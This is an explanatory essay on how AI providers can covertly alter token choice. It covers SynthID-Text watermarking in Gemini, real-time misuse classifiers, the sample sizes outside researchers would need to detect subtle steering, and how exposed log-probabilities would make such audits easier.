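Google has altered how Gemini chooses tokens on a large scale, to watermark its text rather than to control tone or opinion. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, SynthID-Text, which uses a secret key to influence which tokens the model picks, leaving a pattern that a detector can later recognise. In a test on nearly 20 million Gemini replies, users rated watermarked and ordinary replies about equally. Dathathri had earlier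 led the work on PPLM.

Google published the method, and its designers meant it to leave the quality and content of the text unchanged. Steering towards an opinion or a product would change the content, so it would be easier for users to notice. Still, the test shows that a provider can intervene in every token of a reply without its users objecting.

Classifiers check GPT-5.6's replies for misuse in biology and computer security as the model writes them. OpenAI warns developers that these checks may block a request or pause the text for several seconds. Users would notice a blocked reply more easily than a small change in the probabilities of certain words, which would look like ordinary variation.

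Researchers who can see only a model's text need many samples to detect subtle steering. Suppose a provider's steering raises the share of replies that mention a certain brand from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an outside researcher would need about 2,300 replies from before the change and as many from after it. Even then, the comparison would not show whether the provider had steered the logits, edited a hidden system prompt or retrained the model.

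Log-probabilities would make the check much easier. Doubling a token's probability raises its log-probability by 0.69, which a researcher could see by comparing a few requests if the service reports the scores it samples from. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta argue that the leakage they found can be a benefit because it lets outsiders check whether a provider has changed its model. Withholding scores protects the provider's secrets but also removes that check.
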